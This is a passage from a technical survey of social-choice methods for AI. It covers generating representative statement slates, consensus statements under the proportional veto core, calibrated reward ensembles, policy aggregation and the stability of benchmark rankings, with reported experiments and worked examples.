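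For the generative query, GPT-4o wrote good compromises for people who already had similar views but was poor at identifying those people, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find them. In a separate test on random groups of four, they scored each statement by its lowest rating within the group. A single statement from the model beat all four members' own statements 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The model predicted these ratings, since the participants never saw the statements.

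### Imperfect queries and a word limit

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with a verifiable theoretical guarantee of representation. That guarantee assumes perfect answers to both queries. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of it still holds when the answers contain errors.

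Boehmer and colleagues allow the discriminative query to be wrong by up to β levels on the rating scale. The generative query may measure support at a level δ too low, find only a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would have, and overlook statements longer than a share μ of the allowed length. A more thorough version of the algorithm guarantees that any group at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size has a member whose assigned statement is at most 2β + δ levels below what the whole group could have had. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, a group needs 32 members instead of 20, and its best-served member may still be three levels short. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss of rating levels from these errors.

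β must be at least as large as the worst prediction error, so one bad prediction can make it large. The average error in the abortion trial was 0.93 levels. If the largest error was 3, the theorem would allow a shortfall as large as the entire scale from 0 to 6, and would therefore guarantee nothing. In simulations with random errors, the slates did much better than the theorem requires.

Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit and divide the words equally among people, so a common opinion gets more words than a rare one. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, and a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The algorithm starts at the top of the rating scale and searches for statements of various lengths. It adds a statement if enough people support it to cover its length, removes those people, and lowers the required rating when it finds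 nothing more.

They built this into a program called PROSE, which uses GPT-4o for both queries, and tested it on four collections of opinions. Three each contained 80 patient reviews of a drug, chosen by rating to ensure disagreement. The fourth contained the comments of 41 people in a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the original writers to rate the slates, so they used a separate GPT-4o prompt to estimate the writers' ratings from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ratings.

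| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE without a word limit | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

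PROSE came first every time, and 14 of its 16 leads were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two exceptions were on the obesity drug, where a model that had read no reviews did nearly as well. A version of PROSE with no word limit chose a fixed number of statements, and its slates were two to three times as long as the others. Even with five statements, it left some people with one that scored very low. With the word limit, PROSE could write short statements for small groups.

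To evaluate PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues wanted a scoring prompt that was independent of the one PROSE used, and they report that the correlation between the two was relatively low. But both prompts are supposed to predict the same people's ratings, so at least one must be inaccurate, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

The slates also fell short of the axiom, according to the scoring prompt's estimates. A single complaint is enough to break it. For each collection, the researchers took 100 of the statements PROSE had generated along the way and checked how many gave a large enough group a complaint. Between 5 and 19 per cent did, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the other methods.

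### Checking a slate when people have seen only part of it

Asking people directly would avoid relying on predictions, but people have limited patience. In a Polis discussion about ridesharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of 10.57, or about 5 per cent. That is enough to estimate how popular each comment is, but justified representation also depends on how the votes overlap. To find a complaint, we need to know who approves an omitted comment but none of the five on the slate. Someone who votes on 11 comments at random has about a 1 in 160 million chance of voting on all six.

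A platform can do better by choosing what to show. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* models this as a series of queries, in each of which a randomly chosen person votes on a small set of comments. Suppose the platform already has a slate of five and shows each person all five plus six others. Covering the 192 omitted comments would take 32 batches. By the sampling formula given earlier, estimating the size of every possible complaint to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,790 people per batch, or 57,000 in all, to check just one slate. Dropping comments early if they attract little support would reduce the number of people needed.

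An audit is easy when the votes are complete. For example, a citizens' assembly of 100 members may have time to put only five of its members' questions to a panel of experts. For each question left out, the auditor counts the members who approve it but none of the chosen five. The selection fails if any count reaches 20.

Auditing with ratings takes only slightly more work. Someone who rates an omitted question 5 and no chosen question above 3 has a complaint at levels 4 and 5. For each omitted question, the auditor counts the people with a complaint at each level, and the selection fails if any count reaches 20. A computer can do this quickly by sorting the ratings. The organisers could run the audit before the session and replace a question if the selection fails. The audit tests the selection only against questions that someone proposed, so it would not detect a concern that 20 people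 share but nobody has put into words.

### Several reward models

A developer can apply the same idea during training by fitting several reward models instead of one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a weighted set of rewards, which they call an ensemble. Each reward votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of votes for y over z, written p̂(y ≻ z), matches the share of people who prefer y. An error of up to ε is allowed on average:

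$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(y \succ z) - P(y \succ z))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

An ensemble is perfectly calibrated for the five voters in the opening section if it puts 60 per cent of its weight on a reward that ranks A, B, C and 40 per cent on one that ranks B, C, A. The developer needs to know only how the annotators split on each pair, not who they are or which groups they belong to.

A small ensemble is enough in principle. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), because each share would be an average of k independent votes. With 25 people, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of responses.

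The comparisons don't reveal anyone's complete preferences, however. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. They therefore build an approximate one in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the vote shares.
2. Find where the current ensemble's predictions differ from those shares.
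3. Fit another reward model to these errors, leaving the earlier ones unchanged.
4. Choose new weights for all the models, and repeat from step 2.

They also prove that an ensemble fitted to enough sampled pairs will be about as well calibrated on new pairs, apart from the noise from asking only a few people about each one. The number of pairs required depends on the VC dimension of the rewards and the size of the ensemble. For eight linear rewards with 768 features each, the formula gives roughly 2 billion pairs to estimate the squared error to within 0.1. The result therefore shows that the method can generalise, but it doesn't provide a useful target for data collection.

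The experiments used far less data. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, on four datasets of 3,217 to 263,256 pairs each. Human annotators had labelled three of the datasets, and other models had scored the fourth. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

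That comparison treats a single reward as choosing one side with certainty. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, such a reward has a squared error of at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry reward that gives the first response a 60 per cent chance has no error on that pair, but it does not provide a separate, consistent set of preferences for each side, which a developer could use to train different versions of a model. The models in each ensemble ranked new responses differently, although those trained on the smallest dataset were the most alike.

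A calibrated ensemble might also contain a reward that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers without losing too much calibration, but when opinion is deeply divided, their theorem excludes only very extreme rewards. For example, if even the best single reward contradicts a random person on 30 per cent of pairs and ε is 0.01, a reward counts as an outlier only if it contradicts people on more than 90 per cent of pairs.

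### Probability in proportion to support

A developer can train one model to give different answers with suitable probabilities, instead of keeping several models. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a population in which slightly more than half prefer y to z. Unless a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, both RLHF and NLHF train it to always choose y. If a few people change their minds and the majority shifts to z, both methods train it to always choose z.

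Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment. If a share w of people rank a response first, the model should produce it with probability at least αw, for some α above zero that may depend on the population. An α of 1 means exact proportionality. They also require that a group can't, by misreporting its preferences, raise the probability of its favourite response above a limit that depends on the group's size. This limit is below 1 unless the group is the whole population.

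Letting a randomly chosen person decide would satisfy both conditions perfectly, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to reproduce that rule. Suppose half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If half rank B, A, C and the rest rank C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half put B first. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these populations, so a calibrated ensemble may match every pairwise share and still misrepresent how many people like B best.

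Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are compatible with the comparisons and build the model's probabilities from those. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to each alternative, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the lowest share A gets in any comparison. For the five voters, this gives ceilings of 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. Probabilities proportional to these ceilings match both the true shares and the 60–40 split that Xiao and colleagues suggested. In either of the evenly split populations, all three ceilings are 50 per cent, so each response gets a probability of one third. For a response that half the people rank first, that is two-thirds of its true share.

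The full method satisfies Pareto efficiency and both of Kim and colleagues' new conditions. It never lowers a response's probability when someone ranks that response higher. The developer can adjust a setting to give up some proportionality for a higher probability of choosing a Condorcet winner.

The conditions assume exact vote shares for the whole population, and they consider only first choices. This is a serious limitation when the alternatives are all possible texts. If 100 people each have a different favourite wording and all rank the same excellent answer second, exact proportionality gives each favourite a probability of 1 per cent and the shared second choice a probability of zero.

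In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) use a form of proportionality that takes account of all of a person's utilities. They construct a randomized way of generating text that lies in the ex-ante core. This means, for example, that a group making up a fifth of the people could not make all its members better off in expectation by assigning a fifth of the probability to texts of its own choice. The same applies to groups of every other size, each with a proportional share of the probability.

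They get this from the distribution over statements that maximises Nash welfare, computed from people's expected utilities. At that maximum, moving a little probability to any statement y can't raise Nash welfare, which implies that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{u_i(y)}{\bar u_i} \le 1$$

where ūᵢ is what person i expects from the current distribution. If a fifth of the people could all do better with a fifth of the probability, their ratios alone would break this inequality. When 60 per cent of people value only one statement and 40 per cent only another, the result is again a 60–40 split. But if everyone values a common answer at 0.9 and only their own favourite wording, out of 100, at 1, the common answer gets all the probability.

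### What a single model should do with a set

If a set of statements has to guide a single policy, its usefulness depends on whether the statements are compatible. A developer could follow all five statements about chatbot personalisation at once, because privacy, user control and accuracy are compatible. The slate on abortion had three statements in favour of legal access, one against abortion, and one that supported legal access in cases of special hardship along with other measures to make abortion rarer. Neither a legislature nor a model that has to follow one policy could act on all five.

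Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to deploy an ensemble. The system can show several answers or combine them into one, pick the model that suits the user's stated preferences, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Showing several answers works for advice and brainstorming, but an assistant that has to send an email or delete a file must choose one action. Matching the model to the user requires knowing what the user wants, and it can leave people hearing only views they already hold. Random choice is proportional across many conversations, but in any one conversation a person may get an answer that they and most other people reject.

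Proportionality is also the wrong goal for some questions. If 10 per cent of annotators believe a false medical claim, a calibrated model would repeat it in a tenth of its answers. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration may be inappropriate on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. The ensemble can't determine which questions these are, so someone has to decide before applying the method.

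The generative query presents a different problem, because nothing in a model's output shows that it has missed a statement. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest ending with a vote. Participants would rate the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. If one did, the organisers could repeat the process or choose a slate that satisfies the condition for the statements people had voted on. This would protect participants against a model that distorted their views, but participants would have to read and rate many more statements.

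## Finding one statement that no group has cause to veto

A slate lets each faction keep its own statement, but a group that must issue a single statement needs one that everyone can accept. The best-known system for writing one is the Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK.

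### The Habermas machine

Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. The system then worked as follows:

1. A language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions.
2. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
3. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
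4. After four such runs, the members themselves rank the four winners, and the Schulze rule picks one.
5. Members criticise the chosen statement, the machine drafts revisions, and the group votes again.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues added a sixth person to each of 75 groups as a mediator. They gave the mediators some training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, so we can't tell from this how professionals would have done.

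The criticisms helped too. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it only because it came later, so the researchers ran another trial in which some of the revisions came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the criticisms. Groups ranked those revisions below the ones that drew on the criticisms.

People's views also moved closer together. Within groups, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion of groups in full agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. A sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population gave similar results over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions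 on Brexit didn't change.

To check whether the machine neglected minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinion each statement resembled. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36.

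Chooi and colleagues object that this is an average, which guarantees nothing to any particular group. The Schulze rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it can choose a statement that only a bare majority prefers, however much everyone else dislikes it. Suppose the five voters in the opening section were using the machine and A, B and C were its drafts. The rule would choose A, which two of the five rank last, although all five rank B first or second.

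A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements people endorsed. It also points out that designers could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more weight.

The essay suggests extending the machine to 1,000 people by seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten and finding a common statement at each table. The machine would then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten clusters' statements into one. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if a majority prevails at each level, 216 people could determine the result by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

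### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core (PVC), which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets a group rule out a share of the statements roughly equal to the group's share of the people. Suppose ten people rank ten statements. Any three of them can block a statement if they all prefer the same eight others to it. The core consists of the statements that no group blocks.

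Larger groups need to agree on less. Two people need nine better statements, so they can block only a statement they both rank last. Six people need five, and all ten need just one, which means that the core satisfies Pareto optimality. One person alone can't block anything, because that would take ten better statements and there are only nine others. In general, with n people and m statements, a group T blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it and

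$$\frac{|T|}{n} + \frac{|S|}{m} > 1$$

In the five-voter example, only B is in the core. The two voters who rank A last are 40 per cent of the people, and the two statements they prefer are 67 per cent of the options. The total is 107 per cent, which is more than 100, so these voters can veto A. C is also ruled out, because everyone prefers B to C. The three voters who prefer A to B are 60 per cent of the people, but A is only a third of the options, so their total is 93 per cent and they can't veto B.

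Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, discuss the same preferences in a society of 100 people and argue that the right winner depends on the decision. If the options are presidential candidates and B wins, 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge B's initiatives. If they are meeting times, choosing A would leave the hall half-empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence. A statement of common ground seems closer to the settlement than to the presidency, since it fails if 40 per cent of the group reject it.

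Moulin proved that the core is never empty when the list of options is finite. He also showed that it is the smallest core of its kind that treats voters alike and always leaves at least one option. It can still be large. When Ianovski and Kondratev simulated 100 voters who ranked 100 options at random, 73 per cent of the options were in the core. With 101 options, the figure fell to 37 per cent, because each voter alone could then block their last choice.

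The core therefore excludes bad statements but doesn't choose among the rest. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the remaining statement with the highest Borda score. The core also doesn't protect people who dislike a statement but can't agree on what would be better. If three people in our group of ten all rank a statement eighth, but each puts a different pair below it, all three prefer fewer than eight of the same alternatives to it, so they can't block it.

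### When the list of statements has no end

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so we can't count what share of them a group prefers. Chooi and colleagues use probability instead. They fix a distribution over statements, for instance a model's output for a given prompt, and write μ(S) for the chance that a single draw falls in the set S. A group T ε-blocks a statement if its members all prefer every statement in S to it and

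$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

The ε-PVC contains the statements that no group ε-blocks. With ε = 0.1, a group of three people in ten can block a statement only if they all prefer alternatives that make up more than 80 per cent of the model's output. With ε = 0, the share has to exceed only 70 per cent. A group's power therefore depends on what the model tends to write, so the choice of distribution is important and has its own section below.

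The tolerance ε is necessary because the exact core can be empty. Suppose a model writes statement 1 half the time, statement 2 a quarter of the time, statement 3 an eighth of the time and so on forever, and everyone prefers higher-numbered statements. The whole population can block a statement if the model has any chance of writing a better one. There is always a better one, so the population blocks every statement. With ε = 0.1, it can't block statement 4, because the model writes a better one only one time in 16.

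For any ε above zero, the ε-PVC makes up at least a share ε of the model's output. To see why, suppose people take turns striking out the remaining statements they like least, each removing a share (1 − ε)/n of the total probability, until a share ε is left. If a group T could block one of the survivors, there would be a set S of statements that all its members prefer to that survivor. They would have struck out the survivor before anything in S, so all their strikes fell outside S. But the statements outside S have a total probability below |T|/n − ε, and the group struck out |T|(1 − ε)/n, which is at least that much. The group would therefore have removed the survivor too.

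### Measuring how strong an objection is

The critical ε of a statement is the smallest ε at which it belongs to the ε-PVC, so lower is better. If the three options in the five-voter example are equally likely, the critical ε is 0.4 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.07 for A, zero for B and 0.33 for C.

Checking every possible group is infeasible, since 100 people can form about 10^30 groups. Ianovski and Kondratev found a fast method for testing whether an option is in the exact core, and Chooi and colleagues extend it to critical ε for a finite list of equally likely statements. For a given statement a, a voter conflicts with another statement if the voter prefers a to it. The method starts with all n voters and the m − 1 other statements. It then removes voters and statements until no conflicts remain, counting m for each voter removed and n for each statement removed.

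The voters who are left all prefer a's remaining rivals to a. If the removals cost as little as possible, this group has the strongest objection that anyone can raise. Writing K for the lowest cost,

$$\text{critical } \varepsilon = \frac{2nm - n - K}{nm} - 1$$

Finding K is a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. The task is to stop all flow from one end of a network of pipes to the other by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. For A in the five-voter example, three voters conflict with both B and C. Removing those voters cuts a capacity of 9 and removing both statements cuts 10, so K is 9 and the formula gives 16/15 − 1, or 0.07 again.

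### Striking out statements until one is left

The formula requires everyone's complete ranking, which nobody has for a large population and an endless list. To find a statement in the ε-PVC without it, Chooi and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Draw τ statements from the model.
2. Pick a person at random and ask which statement on the list they like least.
3. Strike out that statement, and repeat with another random person until only one is left.

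The number of statements to draw is

$$\tau = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\,\ln\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

The last statement is in the ε-PVC with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula does not depend on the size of the population or on the model's distribution.

The proof first shows that the last statement is in the exact core for the sampled people and statements. Suppose nine people reduce ten statements to one. Three of them could block the survivor only if they all preferred the same seven statements to it. But each of the three struck out a different statement while the survivor was still on the list, so each liked the statement they struck less than the survivor. Those three statements can't be among the seven, and neither can the survivor, which leaves only six. The same argument works for any number of people.

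Next, the proof has to connect the sample to the population. Chooi and colleagues need the sample to represent only certain groups accurately, because representing every possible group would take far too many people. Each sampled statement outside the ε-PVC has at least one blocking group in the population and a set of statements that the group prefers to it. The proof uses one such pair for each statement. The shares of the group and its preferred set add up to more than 1 + ε. If the sample understates each share by no more than ε/4, the total is still above 1, so the group's sampled members can block the statement within the sample, and it can't be the survivor.

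So the proof needs just two estimates for each sampled statement. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 10,800, so there are about 21,600 estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, each has at most a 1.4 in a million chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is too low is at most about 3 per cent.

Nobody could do this by hand, because the first person alone would have to find their least favourite among 10,800 statements. Comparing two statements at a time is easier, and people can find their least favourite by carrying the worse one forward to the next comparison, but the whole procedure would then take about 58 million comparisons. Chooi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding a member of the exact core takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of people times the number of statements. The proof covers only that step, so a method that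 doesn't find a member of the sample's exact core might need fewer.

The procedure also relies on honest answers. Suppose one person ranks the statements A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, A, C, and the first person strikes first. If both are honest, the first strikes C and the second strikes A, which leaves B. But if the first person strikes B instead, the second strikes C, which leaves the first person with their favorite, A.

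### Why recognising a good statement takes longer than drawing one

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 30 draws are enough to include a member of the ε-PVC, but the strike-out procedure needs 10,800 to identify one. Some of this difference comes from loose constants in the proof, but Chooi and colleagues show that identifying a member requires on the order of 1/ε² draws.

Suppose a model writes only two statements, and half the population prefers each. If the first has probability 0.5 + 2ε, the people who prefer it can block the second, because 0.5 + 2ε is greater than 0.5 + ε. If the probabilities are the other way round, only the second statement is acceptable. Asking people won't help, since they split evenly in both cases, so the only way to find out is to see which statement the model writes more often. (The published proof uses probabilities of 0.5 ± ε, but then neither half can block anything,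 because the definition requires a strict inequality. Doubling the difference fixes this and still gives a bound of order 1/ε².)

With ε = 0.01, the task is to tell 52 per cent from 48 per cent. Five draws have a 97 per cent chance of including the acceptable statement, but identifying it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,700 draws.

The same is true of questions to voters. If the two statements are equally likely and a share 0.5 + 2ε of people prefer the first, only the first is acceptable, and finding out which statement the majority prefers again takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can always succeed with fewer draws, or with fewer questions about people's least favourite statement, than the strike-out procedure uses. A mistake in these examples would do little harm, though, because the wrong statement only just fails the test. With ε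 = 0.01, its critical ε is 0.02.

### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested their approach on six political topics with simulated voters and statements. For each trial, they took 100 adults from a collection of synthetic personas, invented profiles with details such as age, job, religion and political views. The language model GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each persona's point of view, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would.

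The researchers ran each voting rule on only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, then computed the critical ε of the winning statement using all 100 of each. To find a member of the core, they used veto by consumption, a rule from Ianovski and Kondratev that doesn't depend on who goes first. Every voter eats away at their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed, and the last statement to disappear wins. The table gives the average critical ε.

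| Topic | Veto by consumption | Borda | Schulze | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
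| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

Veto by consumption ranked first on every topic, and 20 voters and statements were enough. The theorem gives no guarantee for samples this small. Its formula requires 67 even for ε = 1, a standard that every statement meets.

These conditions were easy, however, because the personas had instructions to look for common ground, so most of their statements were already conciliatory. A randomly chosen statement had a critical ε below 0.01 in 58 per cent of cases on abortion and in more than 70 per cent on each of the other topics.

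Plurality did worse than picking at random every time, probably because a statement can win with a few first-place rankings while most people rank it near the bottom. The Schulze rule was usually fine, with an average critical ε of only about one percentage point even on abortion. Its rare failures are more worrying for a system that is supposed to protect minorities. The 99th percentile on abortion was 0.143 for both Schulze and Borda, and 0.016 for veto by consumption. There were only about 40 trials per topic, so these percentiles mostly reflect the one or two worst trials.

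Chooi and colleagues also applied the rules to real rankings, including some from participants in the Habermas machine trials. This time they gave each rule the complete rankings. The rules performed in the same order, with Borda the best of the standard rules and plurality the worst.

A language model can also skip the vote and write a compromise itself. The researchers tried this with four levels of information, first for a mixed population and then for one made up only of conservative personas. On abortion, the average critical ε was:

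| Method | Mixed population | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees the topic and 20 voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model wrote good compromises for a mixed population without knowing anything about the voters, but for conservative voters its statement did worse than one picked at random from the list. A critical ε of 0.2775 is roughly what a statement would get if 64 per cent of the voters all preferred the same 64 per cent of the statements to it. Describing the voters to the model helped more than showing it their rankings, but the critical ε was still about 80 times as high as with veto by consumption.

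For an all-progressive population, the statement the model generated from the topic alone had a critical ε of only 0.0185, so its default compromise on abortion was much closer to what progressives would accept. The problem was smaller on other topics, such as healthcare, where the critical ε for conservatives was 0.0050.

More information sometimes made the model's choice worse. In the mixed population, when the researchers asked the model to choose from all 100 statements, its choice on abortion averaged 0.0013, almost as good as veto by consumption. When they also gave it 20 voters' rankings, the average rose to 0.0593, about as bad as choosing at random.

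Language models wrote the compromise statements and simulated the conservative voters, so the experiment didn't test whether real conservatives would rank the statements the same way.

### Policies, permissions and rankings

The veto core can also be used to choose a policy, meaning a rule that tells a system what to do in every situation. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider people who want different things from one such system. A person's rewards have no natural scale, so the obvious method of maximising the sum of everyone's rewards can choose a different policy when one person's rewards are doubled, even though that person's preferences are unchanged.

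Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, so each person can veto a share of its volume instead of a share of a list. Suppose a guard divides the day between two warehouses, and three of four people care only about the north one. Each person in turn removes a quarter of all the possible schedules, choosing the ones they like least from those that remain. The three remove every schedule that gives the south more than a quarter of the day, and the fourth removes every schedule that gives it less. The guard therefore spends a quarter of the day in the south. A majority vote would have left the south unguarded. With more complicated policies, each person removes a slice of the shape, and a computer estimates volumes to work out where to cut.

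They also propose quantile fairness, which looks for a policy that everyone ranks above as large a share of all policies as possible. There is always a policy that each person ranks above at least 37 per cent of the others. In one simulation, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and only one warehouse could be monitored at a time. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.02 under quantile fairness and 0.44 when the system maximised total reward. The researchers didn't include the veto core in these tests.

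Sometimes a society has to decide which options are acceptable rather than pick a single winner, for instance when setting limits on what an AI system may say. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. Any number of options can pass, including none. Each person ranks the options and also marks the ones they accept. The ordinary veto core ignores these marks, so it can pass an option that nobody accepts and reject others that nearly everyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore let people join a group blocking an option only if they find that option unacceptable.

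Unpopular options can still get through, because people who all reject an option may not agree on enough better ones. To prevent this, the researchers measure a blocking group as a share of the people who accept the option, instead of the whole population. If seven people in ten accept an option, the other three count as 3/7, or 43 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. If only four accept it, the other six count as 150 per cent and can always block it.

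One of their tests used 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any response as unacceptable. In 50 cases, accepting every response with majority approval let through at least one that a minority was large and united enough to block. In 52 cases, the veto core without the new weighting passed a response that fewer than half accepted. The weighted version rules out both failures by design, but it was still rather permissive. In 175 cases at least one response was acceptable to everyone, and in most of these the weighted version also passed another response that somebody rejected. Dong and colleagues offer a further filter to prevent this.

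*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto core from a single winner to a complete ranking. The first-place option must meet the usual standard, and the standard loosens with each lower place because every option must go somewhere. A ranking can pass this test for each option separately and still put several options that the same group opposes near the top. The paper's stronger version limits how many of those options can appear there. If we reverse every ranking, including the result, this limit becomes a guarantee of proportional representation, because the group's disliked options become its favourites and those kept near the bottom move to the top. Adapted versions of multi-seat election methods, such as the single transferable vote, can therefore produce such rankings quickly.

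## Ranking AI systems with tests as the voters

Developers and users also need rankings of the models themselves. Here the models are the alternatives and the tests are the voters. A mathematics test and a coding test each rank the models by score, but in different orders. A benchmark suite, which is a collection of tests, has to combine these rankings into one leaderboard.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) distinguish cardinal suites, which average each model's scores, from ordinal suites, which use only the models' rankings on each test. Most ordinal suites, including the widely used HELM, compute a mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a random rival on a random test. Ranking models by mean win rate is equivalent to ranking them by Borda score. If the five voters in the opening section were tests and A,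 B and C were models, B would rank first with a win rate of 0.7 against A's 0.6, although A beats B on three of the five tests.

### When a weak model changes the order at the top

Zhang and Hardt show that Arrow's theorem applies to ordinal benchmark suites. Mean win rate fails the theorem's independence condition, so adding a model can change the order of two others.

In their example, four tests rank three models X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. Then someone adds a fourth model that comes immediately below Y on every test. Y beats it nine times and X beats it only six, so Y now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The published example gives X 17, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

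Averaging scores avoids this problem, because adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But it gives more influence to tests with widely spread scores. Suppose model X scores 90 and 60 on two yes-or-no tests and model Y scores 70 and 75, so X leads by 75 to 72.5 on average. If half the answers in the first test's key were replaced with random ones, X would score about 70 on it and Y about 60. X would still lead on that test, but Y would lead on average by 67.5 to 65.

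Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive real suites are to changes like these. For cardinal suites, they looked for the mix of random answers that would reorder the models most. For ordinal suites, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for the lower-ranked models whose inclusion would most reorder that top fifth. They also measured diversity, meaning how much the tests disagree, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones.

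More diverse suites were more sensitive. Across the cardinal suites, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order. GLUE, a suite of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11 per cent of its pairs could change order. For OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, the figures were 0.82 and 54 per cent. The correlation was weaker across the 11 ordinal suites, at 0.61. The software package from this research, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), includes a continuing comparison of benchmarks on diversity and sensitivity.

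Some trade-off is unavoidable, since nothing can reorder the models if all the tests agree. The figures also describe the worst changes the researchers could find. In the cardinal suites, they allowed at least 99 per cent of a test's answers to become random. That practically removes the test, so it is debatable whether the change is irrelevant. When they kept at least a tenth of each test's answers intact, some models could still move by 18 to 71 per cent of the ranking's length, depending on the suite.

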